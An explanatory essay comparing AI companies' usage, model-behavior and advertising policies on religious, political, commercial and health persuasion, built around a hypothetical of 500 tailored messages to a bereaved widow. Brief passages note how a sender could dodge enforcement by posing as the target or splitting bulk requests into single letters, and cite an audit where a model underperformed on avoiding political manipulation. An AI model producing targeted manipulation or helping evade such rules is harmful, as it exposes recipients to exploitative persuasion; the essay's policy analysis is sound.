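# Whether AI usage policies should treat religious, political, commercial and health persuasion alike

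## What would it mean to treat different kinds of persuasion alike?

Companies that run AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish rules on what people may use them for, and some of these rules cover persuasion. In the broad sense, persuasion is any attempt, fair or unfair, to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. A language model can write a sermon, a campaign letter, a sales email or a vaccination reminder with about equal ease, and it can write thousands of them, each tailored to its reader.

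OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which govern ChatGPT among other products, forbid customers to use the company's models for political campaigning. The list of forbidden uses does not include proselytizing, which here means trying to persuade someone to adopt, change or leave a religion (arguing a believer into atheism counts). Whether that is a gap or a sensible distinction depends on what treating the two alike means, and it can mean more than one thing.

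### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

A nurse who shows a patient how many people her age go to hospital with flu each winter, and then suggests a vaccine, is persuading her by giving reasons. A shop that tells a customer only two are left, when the warehouse is full, is manipulating him. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the target's judgment, in this case with a lie. A landlord who threatens to evict tenants unless they vote his way is coercing them. He doesn't change their opinion of the ballot, but they risk losing their homes if they act on it.

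Philosophers have no agreed test for whether unclear cases of persuasion count as manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, writes that the field still lacks a broad theory of what manipulation is and of its moral status. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has ten everyday tactics to choose from. He can charm her, nag her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, or heighten a fear she already has. Most people would call at least some of these manipulation, but it is harder to say what they have in common. If manipulation must bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then none of Irving's tactics qualifies, because Tonya keeps reasoning throughout. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence,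 which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. That definition covers deception and misdirection well, but it fits guilt trips and nagging badly because the target would almost certainly notice them.

A company that forbids manipulation has to decide for itself where manipulation starts, and it can define the term too broadly. If every influence other than reasoned argument and coercion counted as manipulation, and all manipulation were wrong, then charm would be wrong too, which few people would accept.

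### Usage policies, behavior specifications and advertising policies

A usage policy sets contractual rules for what customers may do with a company's models. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the chatbot Claude, are a contract between the company and the user that incorporates the usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products: individuals, businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' end users. Anthropic can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user who breaks it. Someone who only receives a message that Claude wrote is not a party to the contract, so the policy protects that person only as far as Anthropic enforces it against the sender.

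A behavior specification describes how the model itself should respond. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, places no duties on customers. OpenAI trains its models toward it and acknowledges that they do not yet fully match it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the document describes the model, not the entire product, and that the usage policies cover how people should use it. A practical reason for this division is that a model can decline to write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities, but it usually cannot tell whether an innocent-looking letter will go to one neighbor or to a hundred thousand strangers. OpenAI makes this point about spam and scams, which it handles mainly outside the specification because the harm depends on what people do with the text afterwards.

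OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) cover what an ad in ChatGPT may contain, which conversations it may appear beside and who may buy one. For example, OpenAI keeps ads for any product out of conversations in which a person's grief or loneliness comes up. These rules bind advertisers, so they don't apply to an email that a customer drafts with ChatGPT and then sends out. A company can therefore apply different rules to the same appeal without contradicting itself, because writing a message and buying space for it are different acts.

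### Rules about subject, side and conduct

A subject-based rule, which lawyers call content-based, applies to a message because of what it is about. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning is an example, though AI companies differ on whether to have such a ban. According to OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, the ban covers producing or sending messages in bulk, whether they support or oppose a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. The ban also depends on how a message is distributed, since OpenAI lets a customer draft a campaign speech that a person will deliver.

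Viewpoint-based rules depend on which side a message takes. *Vaccine Discouragement*, a policy of Facebook's owner, Meta, bars ads that discourage people from getting vaccinated but puts no matching limit on ads that encourage it. Meta does allow ads that challenge local laws requiring vaccination. The company has therefore taken a side on whether vaccines are safe and effective, but it lets advertisers argue about whether the state should require them.

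Conduct-based rules restrict how someone persuades, whatever the subject, and are the closest AI policies come to ignoring content. Anthropic, for example, forbids customers to create fake personas that mislead people about how widely others hold a view. Inventing fifty parishioners to promote a church would break this rule, as would inventing fifty diners to promote a restaurant.

Applying a rule against manipulation can require a judgment about the subject of the message. Anthropic forbids products that use manipulative techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making, so someone has to decide which techniques are manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty about a plan is perhaps not manipulation if the plan is seriously immoral. If a message makes its reader feel guilty for staying away from church or skipping a vaccine, a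 reviewer may therefore have to decide whether that choice is wrong before deciding whether the guilt is manipulative. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can make such judgments neutrally.

### The 500 messages

Suppose a customer gives a model a list of 500 people with their ages and recent life events, such as a birth, a move, a divorce or a death in the family. He asks for 500 messages, each adapted to its recipient. Four versions of this request differ only in whether the messages urge people to join a church, vote for a ballot measure, buy a meal subscription or get a flu vaccine.

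In this example, the customer signs with his real name, states nothing false and obtained the list lawfully. These conditions exclude easy cases such as a lying message, which a rule against deceit would stop on any of the four subjects. That leaves the combination of scale and targeting. Targeting means using information about particular people to choose or adapt a message for them.

One woman on the list is 71 and lost her husband in the spring. The church version tells her about a bereavement group that meets on Thursdays. The ballot version tells her that the measure would pay for home visits to older people who live alone. The meal company's version says that cooking for one is a chore, and the vaccine version warns that flu is more dangerous after 65. The customer, the model, the data and the number of messages are the same in all four versions, but much else differs.

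| The message urges her to | What she commits | If she regrets it | What anyone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a church | Time, often money, sometimes her circle of friends | She can leave, perhaps at the cost of those friends | Meeting times and accounts; there is no agreed test for doctrine |
| Vote for a ballot measure | One vote, with effects on everyone | She cannot take back a vote once the count is over | The text of the measure; its effects are a matter of forecasts |
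| Buy a meal subscription | Money | She can cancel | Price, ingredients, delivery |
| Get a flu vaccine | An appointment and a small medical risk | She cannot take back the dose | Trial results and safety records |

Mentioning a personal fact can inform someone in one message and pressure her in another. A widow's age can be a medical reason to get a vaccine, so a message that mentions it gives her something to reason with. Her husband's death is no evidence that a church's teaching is true, though it is a fair reason to tell her about a bereavement group. A skilled writer can also use the same fact to inform and pressure her in a single sentence.

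### Three meanings of "alike"

Treating the four versions alike would most simply mean that the AI company writes one rule and applies it to all of them. Suppose the rule requires evidence for every factual claim. The vaccine campaign can cite its trials, and the meal company can cite its price list and keep its whole message. The church can document the Thursday group but not the resurrection, so it would have to drop its central message.

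"Alike" can also mean that complying with the rules is about equally hard for every sender. The company might exempt religious doctrine from the evidence rule to even out that burden. Timing raises a similar problem. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires advertisers in designated countries to complete an authorization process before they run ads about a referendum or ballot initiative. If an AI company required authorization from all four senders and the process took a month, the meal company would lose a month of sales. A ballot campaign that applied three weeks before the vote would not be authorized until after it. Equal burdens would require a faster process for campaigns, so the rule would have to be worded differently for them.

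A third meaning is equal protection for listeners, so that the widow is no more likely to fall for a false or exploitative message on one subject than on another. By this standard, the exemption for doctrine is a defect, because it protects her less against a false claim about salvation than against one about meals. And if she would lose one month's fee through a mistaken subscription but her savings and friendships through a mistaken conversion, equal protection might require a stricter rule for the church's messages than for the meal company's, which would restore the unequal burden that the exemption was meant to remove.

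A single rule can satisfy all three meanings only where the domains do not differ in ways relevant to it. A ban on forged signatures probably satisfies all three, but a rule on targeted messages may not. So a critic who points out that a policy names politics but not religion has shown a difference in wording, and still has to show that it leaves speakers or listeners worse off.

### One rule or several?

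Someone who wants one rule can argue from the widow's position. In every version, a stranger has used her bereavement to find the words most likely to move her, and has done much the same to 499 other people at almost no cost. If that is unfair when he is selling dinners, it is hard to see why a better cause would make it fair. On the hidden-influence account, the cases are also alike because she doesn't know what the sender knew about her or how he used it unless he tells her.

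The customer might answer that some adaptation is unavoidable, since everyone who writes a letter has a reader in mind. Defenders of nudges, the small design choices that steer people's decisions without forcing them, similarly argue that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the inevitability of some influence does not justify every deliberate use of it. Passengers on a packed subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. A single rule is also easier to administer, because the company does not have to sort messages by subject and risk making mistakes or playing favorites.

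One argument for separate rules is that the risk may differ between domains. A technique that persuades people in one domain may have little effect in another, and even in commerce, scholars have long disagreed about how much persuasion achieves. In 1958, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man beset by demons that make him crave silk shirts at one moment and kitchenware at another. In 1997, Michael Phillips assembled a large body of evidence and argued that some advertising does manipulate people, but that its critics vastly overestimate its power.

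Even if the four sets of messages worked equally well, the stakes would differ. If 500 people regret buying a meal subscription, each bears a private loss that ends when they cancel, but 500 votes can decide a local measure that binds people who never received a message. A vaccine can protect people around the person who takes it, so its effects on others are a reason to want the persuasion to succeed. The standards of truth differ too. A reviewer can check a claim about a vaccine against trial data and guidance from health authorities, but has nothing comparable for a claim about God. An instruction to be accurate therefore restrains the vaccine campaign much more than the church.

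The senders' rights also matter. Many legal systems protect religious and political speech more strongly than advertising, and an AI company might want to follow that ranking even where the law doesn't require it to. This consideration conflicts with the one about stakes. A person's faith and vote matter more to her than her choice of dinner. That is a reason to protect her more closely from a stranger's tailored appeals about them, but it also gives churches and campaigns a stronger claim than a meal company to be allowed to make such appeals.

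## What do AI companies' rules say about each kind of persuasion?

New versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies took effect in November 2026, and they now differ most on politics. OpenAI forbids using its models for mass political campaigning, even when the content is true and the sender is named. Anthropic used to have a similarly broad ban, but it now lets political campaigns use Claude for much the same purposes as a shop or a charity, provided they do not deceive or intimidate anyone. Neither company has a rule about religious persuasion. For health and commercial persuasion, both rely mostly on rules against falsehood, fraud and unqualified advice.

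| Kind of persuasion | OpenAI's usage policies | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | No mass messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure; no lobbying | No content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups | No false political information; no mass messages to voters that hide their automated origin |
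| Religious | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Commercial | No fraud, scams or spam | No help with illegal schemes | No fraud, spam, fake reviews, deceptive products or predatory practices |
| Health | No tailored advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is involved | Information instead of definitive medical advice, unless a developer changes this default | No false or misleading health information; a qualified person must review individual medical recommendations |
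| Any subject | No manipulation, deception or exploiting of vulnerabilities | No targeted or scaled manipulation | No fake personas; no products that use manipulative techniques |

### OpenAI's ban on mass campaigning

OpenAI's ban on political campaigning applies to every user, so a retired teacher who wants to email her whole town about a school levy has to follow it just as a party does. It covers individualized campaign messages even if a person reviews each one before sending it. It also bars campaigns from using ChatGPT to choose which voters get which letter, even if they wrote all the letters themselves, and from running chatbots that talk to voters or donors.

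Campaigns can still use OpenAI's models to summarize polls, analyze data, write internal memos, brainstorm slogans and draft speeches for a person to deliver. A candidate may therefore use ChatGPT to help write a speech for ten thousand people in a stadium, but her volunteers may not use it to write emails to five hundred. OpenAI seems to be concerned about text that a machine produces or adapts in bulk and that nobody has to deliver in person, since audience size cannot explain the difference. The company gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled". It tells campaigns to ask themselves whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts such messages or automates sending them.

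The definition covers candidates, parties and ballot measures, so it excludes a mass mailing that argues abortion is wrong in a year when no abortion measure is on the ballot. A church could therefore send its members the same moral argument two years in a row and break the rule only in the year of the referendum. If the mailing asked readers to press their legislators for a new law, the separate ban on lobbying might apply, but OpenAI's help article does not define lobbying.

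For everything else, OpenAI has a general rule that customers may not use its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. A preacher who used ChatGPT to frighten bereaved people into handing over their savings would break this rule, as would someone who used it to sell fake cures. But the rule does not forbid honest mass persuasion, which OpenAI prohibits in only one of the four domains, politics. The latest revision did not change this. OpenAI's summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), covers the training of rival models, the protection of minors, high-stakes uses, national security and resellers of model access, but not campaigning.

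### The Model Spec and "Change my view"

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model not to produce content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views" of particular individuals or demographic groups. OpenAI sets this political rule at what it calls root level, so neither the businesses that build on the model nor their users can switch it off. A business can, however, override the instruction to give medical information without definitive medical advice, which is set at developer level.

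OpenAI's examples show that it uses "manipulate" broadly here. One forbidden request is for a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. Nothing in the request calls for lying or exploiting a weakness. Aiming a political argument at a demographic group appears to be enough to count as manipulation, although the model is allowed to write the same argument for a general audience. Many such letters would not be manipulative in the narrower sense of bypassing or impairing the reader's judgment.

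In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old man with two young daughters, who cares about AI policy, is thinking of voting for Candidate X. He wants to stress-test his beliefs and ends his message with "Change my view." OpenAI wants the model to explain that it cannot engage in tailored political persuasion, then offer information relevant to his interests and general arguments for Candidate Y. A flat refusal counts as a failure because it does not help him. Arguing outright that X would be terrible for AI policy also counts as a failure. OpenAI notes that if the model did this, anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they want to manipulate.

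The approved answer differs only slightly from the forbidden one. In the approved answer, the model still brings up AI policy and mentions the man's daughters. It may choose facts to suit him but may not tailor an argument to him, though much of skilled persuasion consists of choosing facts.

Suppose the same man asks the model to change his mind about God. He lost his faith at college and is thinking of raising his daughters without religion. The political rule does not apply, so the model could argue from his own circumstances, for instance that a congregation would surround his daughters with adults who know them. It could also tailor an argument against belief to a churchgoer who asked for the best case. It would still have to avoid manipulation, but an honest argument can be fitted to someone's life without being manipulative.

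OpenAI's worry about impostors still applies to religion. A missionary or an atheist brother-in-law could pose as this man as easily as a campaign worker could, and paste the answer into a letter. If that risk justifies giving a sincere voter a weaker answer, OpenAI needs a further reason for accepting the same risk with religion.

The best reason to allow personally tailored arguments about religion but not politics is probably that a ban would hurt sincere askers. Someone who asks about God is often asking about his own life, and a reply that ignored his marriage or his father's death would be of little use to him. A voter can get more from general arguments. This reason has some force, but it also counts against the political rule. Someone who asks for an argument knows which facts about himself he supplied, so the usual complaint about targeting, that a stranger has secretly chosen words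 to fit the reader, does not apply. Extending the rule to religion would protect people targeted by impostors but hurt people exploring their own faith or doubts, a tradeoff OpenAI already accepts for voters.

OpenAI has since replaced the October 2025 text. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a version organized around five values, including human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the most basic commitments unchanged. Those commitments include one against targeted or scaled manipulation on any subject. A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that the model should stay objective by default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, as the man who asks for the case for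 faith does, but the model should not guess which one they would like.

It is less certain whether the political rule kept its wording. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions of the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the rule. The note on the October 2026 version, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, doesn't mention one either. These notes are summaries that leave out small edits, so they are weak evidence that the wording stayed the same. A rule in the Spec also doesn't guarantee that models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's principles 79% of the time on average but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

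### How Anthropic moved from subject to conduct

Anthropic's early policy was close to OpenAI's. It forbade businesses to use its models for political campaigning or lobbying. In June 2024 the company adopted a broader ban, which barred all users from using Claude to promote or advocate a particular political "candidate, party, issue or position". The ban applied at any scale, and the words "issue or position" extended it well beyond elections. Read literally, it barred a student from getting help with an opinion piece in favor of bicycle lanes, but not with a pamphlet in favor of Buddhism.

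Anthropic dropped its blanket restrictions on political uses in a revision that took effect in September 2025, saying they had also limited legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. It then prohibited political uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes. It also kept a ban on personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data, even when no deception was involved. A campaign could ask Claude for a persuasive leaflet, but not for a different leaflet for each voter on a list.

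The policy that took effect on November 12, 2026 no longer contains the targeting clause, either in its section on democratic processes or anywhere else. Rijo (2026), writing for a trade readership in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, also concluded that campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalized vote targeting.

The remaining restrictions on the use of personal data do not fill the gap. Anthropic forbids customers from breaking privacy laws, misusing private information such as health data, or inferring people's political opinions or religious beliefs from biometric data such as face scans. It also forbids compiling profiles of people for sale or disclosure without their knowledge, but only when this is done to further another use that the policy prohibits. That clause does not apply to a campaign that lawfully holds a voter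 file and uses it to write honest letters, because the policy prohibits neither.

In the same revision, Anthropic added a section on deceptive campaigns that applies to any subject. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company did this after seeing state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across the policy under headings including elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section gathers these rules and covers deceptive activity "of any kind (whether political or commercial)".

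In addition to fake personas, customers may not create fake media outlets or organizations to mislead people about who is speaking. They may not spread content through a network of seemingly independent websites to hide its common source, or publish such sites so that search engines and AI systems repeat their claims. They also may not build tools for others to do these things. These rules apply whether the message is political, commercial or religious.

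Politics still has its own section, which mostly applies the same prohibitions to elections. It bans messages that falsely appear to come from a candidate, misleading information about voting procedures, and the use of deception or intimidation to discourage people from voting. One clause goes further than the rules for other subjects by barring customers from using Claude for mass robocalls or automated mailings that hide from voters or officials that a machine produced them. For other audiences, Anthropic forbids bots that claim to be human and requires chatbots that talk to the public to disclose that they are AI, but it has no similar rule for mass mailings that don't mention that a machine produced them.

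Under the 2025 text, a mattress company could have Claude write one letter for new parents and another for people with back pain, but a campaign for a new hospital could not do the same with the same list. Dropping the targeting clause removed this odd difference. However, targeting can exploit people without lying to them, and Anthropic's remaining rules against that are less clear than its rules on deception. The ban on manipulative techniques applies to anyone who deploys, develops or supports "a product or service" that uses them. A campaign's chatbot would be a product or service, but the policy leaves open whether a batch of letters is one.

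### Health and commerce

Both companies' rules on health persuasion deal partly with whether claims are true and partly with who is qualified to advise. Anthropic forbids creating or spreading false or misleading information on medical, health or science issues. The wording is neutral between supporters and opponents of a treatment, but it constrains one side of some disputes much more than the other. For example, a campaign can support the claim that vaccines prevent severe flu, but not the claim that they cause autism. Anthropic's rule is milder in this respect than Meta's ban on ads discouraging vaccination, because opponents of vaccines would not break it by making true statements about side effects, as long as they didn't mislead people by leaving out other facts.

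When a customer uses Claude to recommend a treatment to a particular person, Anthropic also requires that someone with the right training review the recommendation before that person receives it and have the authority to change it. The recipient must also be told that AI helped produce it. General information and wellness content on matters such as sleep and nutrition are exempt. OpenAI's equivalent is narrower because it applies to tools that give others tailored advice of a kind that requires a license, and much health advice does not require a license.

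These requirements protect patients from bad advice, whatever the adviser's motive. A doctor who wants to persuade a smoker to quit faces the same check as an app that neutrally lists his options. Both companies address unfair persuasion in health messages only through their general rules on manipulation.

Both companies accept commercial persuasion as normal and forbid its abuses. OpenAI names fraud, scams and spam. Anthropic's list is longer and includes fake reviews, deceptive products, pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection. Anthropic also bans deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people because of their age, a disability or a "specific social or economic situation". Its examples for this clause are all financial, but the wording is not limited to selling. A church that pressed a lonely pensioner for ever larger donations could break this rule if a reviewer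 judged the pressure abusive.

An advertiser who avoids these abuses can use either company's models to produce targeted sales messages at scale, but OpenAI bars political campaigns from using its models this way. Its separate rules for ads shown in ChatGPT exclude all political ads.

### Where religion appears

OpenAI's usage policies do not mention religion. Anthropic's policy mentions it in two places, barring customers from discriminating on the basis of religion and from inferring a person's religion from biometric data. The Model Spec of October 2025 bars the model from producing hateful content on grounds that include religion. These rules protect people because of the faith they have, but none addresses attempts to change it.

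Rules that apply to every subject fill part of this gap. If a ministry invented converts who said prayer had cured their diabetes and told readers they could stop taking insulin, it would break Anthropic's rules on both fake personas and health information. Spreading falsehoods about a rival church would count as misleading information about a group.

Other cases are harder to place. Suppose a religious group runs a free marriage-counseling site and does not reveal that it pays for the site until a visitor has grown attached to her counselor. The counselor uses his real name, so he is not a fake persona. Anthropic forbids concealing the sponsorship of content "intended to influence public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers", but this does not clearly cover a woman deciding which church to join, unless "decision-makers" includes anyone making a decision. The rule against manipulative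 products might protect her better, if a reviewer judged that the delay impaired her decision. The wording about public opinion and officials fits lobbying and politics better than conversion, which is unsurprising because Anthropic wrote the rule after catching propagandists and marketing firms.

Other developers' policies from the same period followed the conduct-based pattern. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, revised in December 2024, did not ban campaigning. It forbade fraud, impersonation, and misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices that were intended to deceive. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1, a downloadable model released in 2024, prohibited disinformation, fraud, spam and fake reviews in general terms. Neither document had a category for proselytizing, so omitting religion was the norm in this comparison, while OpenAI's ban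 on honest political campaigning was the exception.

### Why politics?

OpenAI has given two main reasons for its ban. In January 2024, ahead of elections in many countries that year, it wrote that it was "still working to understand how effective our tools might be for personalized persuasion" (OpenAI, 2024). It would not let people build applications for political campaigning and lobbying until it knew more.

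In January 2024, OpenAI based its ban on political uses on uncertainty about how well its models could do personalized persuasion. Waiting is reasonable when a tool might be dangerous and nobody has measured the danger, but this uncertainty applied to every kind of personalized persuasion. OpenAI had not said that it understood how well its models could sell insurance or win religious converts, yet it let customers use them for both. To justify banning only political uses, it also had to assume that mistakes in politics would do more harm.

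One reason to restrict political persuasion is that an election binds everyone, and nobody can rerun it if voters later learn that a machine wrote to each of them. A ban on all personalized persuasion would also have banned ordinary marketing, one of the most obvious commercial uses of a language model. These reasons explain fairly well why OpenAI would restrict political persuasion and leave commercial persuasion alone. They explain less about religion, where a mistake can also be serious, though it doesn't bind other people.

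By 2026, OpenAI had changed its reason for limiting some campaign uses. It now writes that the limits should give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains the limits by saying that the public, policymakers, campaigns and companies are still developing norms for the use of AI in politics.

OpenAI's newer reason for the ban, that society needs time to adapt, does not depend on how persuasive the models are. Even if a tailored letter worked no better than a generic one, society might still need time to decide whether voters should know that a machine wrote it. This makes the ban easier to defend if experiments find little persuasive effect. It also makes the ban harder to end than under the earlier reason, which implied a test, because OpenAI has not said what adaptation would look like or who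 would declare it complete.

Churches have no settled norms for AI persuasion either. A congregation may not have decided whether its pastor should use AI to write condolence letters, or whether a mission may send ten thousand AI-written letters. If unsettled norms justify a pause on AI persuasion in politics, they seem to justify one in religion too.

OpenAI could reply that a temporary ban makes sense for politics because political institutions are already working on the problem. The company has endorsed a US Senate bill against deceptive AI content about federal candidates, and a ban could hold while the legislature deliberates. Religion, on this view, has no single body that could settle the question for everyone, so a pause might never end. The reply is reasonable, but it only addresses who can write the rules. A person who receives a tailored appeal from a church in the meantime is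 no better prepared for it than a voter would be.

Anthropic's reasons have moved in the opposite direction, from caution about a subject toward evidence about conduct. It loosened the political ban because the ban obstructed legitimate work, and it wrote the new section on deception in response to misuse it had observed. Rules made this way are easier to justify clause by clause, but they depend on what investigators have already found. A company can detect fake news sites by the traces they leave across many accounts, but a sincere missionary who writes tailored letters to lonely people leaves no such traces and may never appear in a threat report, even if he does harm.

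Political content is also one of the areas where the public is least likely to agree with OpenAI. OpenAI compared people's judgments of model answers with those of a model applying the Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### Persuasion leaves the Preparedness Framework

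OpenAI once treated persuasion as a general danger. In December 2023, it published its Preparedness Framework, which described how it tests new models for severe risks before release. The framework tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy, and persuasion. The persuasion category covered convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them, and was not limited to politics. In 2024, OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three categories.

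In April 2025 OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework. The revised framework focused on severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and OpenAI judged that the risks of persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria. It said it would address them instead through the Model Spec's prohibition on manipulating political views, investigations of influence operations, and continued study of how persuasive its models are.

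Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who formerly led the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that OpenAI was wrong to downgrade the risk of persuasion while language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether the company was putting revenue first. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and media policy, objected that the decision ignored context, because persuasion can be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments.

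There is a case for OpenAI's decision to move persuasion out of its framework for catastrophic risks. Persuasion mostly does harm in small amounts spread over many people, which thresholds of deaths and dollars would not have measured well, and a usage policy can respond to it more directly. But the move also changed the scope of the protection. The old category covered attempts to change any belief, while the first substitute OpenAI named covers political views. If a model had become unusually good at drawing people into or out of a religious movement, the old test would have registered it, provided the evaluators had looked for it. OpenAI now has no published threshold at which such a finding would delay a release.

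In January 2024, OpenAI banned campaigning until it knew more about personalized persuasion. Fifteen months later, it dropped its formal commitment to measure persuasion before each release, which is also hard to reconcile with its reason for the ban. The company may well have kept studying persuasion privately, but outsiders lost a regular way to find out what it had learned.

### The 500 messages under the two policies

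The customer with the list of 500 names is honest, signs his real name and wants each message adapted to its recipient.

If he uses OpenAI's model to write the messages for the ballot measure, he breaks the usage policies before he sends any of them. The help article forbids individualized campaign messages for distribution, even if he intends to read all 500. If the Model Spec's rule hasn't changed since 2025, the model should also refuse, because each letter is political persuasion aimed at a specific person. He may ask for one letter that makes the same case to everyone. He could also use ChatGPT to prepare a talk and give it at the widow's community center.

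The same customer can probably have his 500 messages whether they promote the church, the meal subscription or the vaccine, but two rules leave some doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit spam without defining it, so unsolicited bulk messages on any subject could break the rules. OpenAI also bans exploiting vulnerabilities, which might cover using a recent death to persuade someone. The church's letter to the widow mentions a bereavement group, and the meal company's letter suggests that cooking for one is a chore. A strict reviewer could object to either letter, though a lenient one would allow both.

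The results come out in a different order under Anthropic's policy. It now permits the ballot version, which would have broken the targeting clause until November 12. The customer still has to consider the clause on automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin, because he signed his own name to letters that Claude wrote and did not mention Claude. The policy does not specify whether silence counts as concealment or whether letters he sends himself are "automated", so the safe course is to add a line at the bottom disclosing the use of AI. The church and the meal company do not need that line.

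The vaccine letter may face the strictest requirements of the four. It tells a woman that she should get a flu shot because she is 71. That looks like recommending a treatment based on an individual's circumstances, and the exemption for general information does not cover content that applies the facts to an individual. If Anthropic reads its rule this way, a qualified person must review each of the 500 letters, and each recipient must be told that AI was involved. The sender could avoid both requirements by writing one leaflet saying that doctors advise people over 65 to get vaccinated, which would contain the same medical advice but be less likely to catch her attention.

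OpenAI's policy puts the greatest burden on the ballot campaign, while Anthropic's possibly puts it on the vaccine campaign. Both put the lightest burden on the church and the meal company. The church's letter is the only one whose central claim nobody can check, and it would change the widow's life the most if it succeeded.

Enforcement could blur even these differences. If the customer uploads the whole list, the conversation shows that he wants targeted messages in bulk. If he instead asks for one letter at a time and describes each recipient as a friend, every request looks like private correspondence, and the company could notice the other 499 letters only by examining his whole account.

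## How do advertising platforms sort persuasion by subject?

OpenAI's rules for advertisers in ChatGPT mention religion, which its usage policies do not. The version dated November 20, 2026 treats each of the four kinds of persuasion differently. A meal company can buy an ad much as any seller of household goods can. A hospital in the United States can advertise only with OpenAI's approval and only in listed health categories. OpenAI refuses ads that argue for or against a candidate, a referendum or a public policy. It also refuses ads that "meaningfully" refer to sensitive social issues, and its examples are abortion, immigration, race, religion and gender identity.

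It is unclear how much the rule on religion excludes. OpenAI placed it under a heading about sensitive topics and events, next to a ban on exploiting tragedies, so the company may have had only religious controversy in mind. A reviewer who read it that way could accept an ad for a church's bereavement group. But the wording covers any meaningful reference to religion, and OpenAI also reviews the page an ad links to. A church's home page will almost certainly refer to religion, so a literal reading would stop a church from linking to it even in an ad for a jazz concert, although the same church can probably use ChatGPT to write 500 tailored letters.

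OpenAI may approve ads in certain health categories, including "disease awareness campaigns without policy advocacy". An ad telling people over 65 that flu could put them in hospital might qualify. If the advertiser added that the state should pay for flu shots, the ad would count as political and OpenAI would reject it. The subject would still be flu, but the advertiser would now be asking for something from the government as well as from the reader.

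This line favors some ways of dealing with an illness over others. A charity worried about lead in drinking water could advertise the symptoms of lead poisoning and suggest a blood test, but it could not ask readers to support replacing the pipes, which may be the better remedy. OpenAI also does not accept ads from government bodies, including public service announcements, so a city health department could not buy the flu ad even if it used the same wording as an approved hospital.

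### The conversation beside the ad

OpenAI has separate rules on which conversations an ad may appear beside. It keeps all ads away from political advocacy, contentious social issues and people's own serious health conditions. Until April 2026, it also kept them away from all medical advice. Now an ad may appear below an answer about choosing a blood pressure monitor, but not below an answer to a user describing their own diagnosis.

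Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* describes a test in which the marketing software company SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts in July 2026. Ads appeared on about 29% of the healthcare prompts, compared with 26% overall. The result shows that a medical subject alone no longer prevents ads from appearing, but not that OpenAI's safeguards failed, because the prompts were shopping questions rather than personal disclosures.

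OpenAI's ad placement rules have no separate category for religion. Someone who asks ChatGPT what to cook during Lent could see an ad for a frying pan below the answer, unless the conversation turns to a religious controversy or a personal hardship. OpenAI bars political ads and also keeps other ads out of political conversations.

Advertisers do not see users' ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company's own system matches ads to the current conversation and, if the user has left personalization on, to past chats and saved memories. An advertiser can describe the topics it is interested in but cannot learn that a particular reader is a widow and rewrite the ad for her, whereas someone who uses ChatGPT to draft letters from a list can use such details to tailor each letter.

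### Identity checks, labels and certificates

Google and Meta accept many of the ads that OpenAI refuses, but with conditions that differ by subject. Google's *Political content* requires advertisers in the United States to be verified before running election ads, and each ad must name who paid for it. Google's definition of election ads covers federal and state politicians, parties and statewide ballot measures. It does not cover local ballot measures, although Google refuses ads about them altogether in a few states, including Maryland and Washington.

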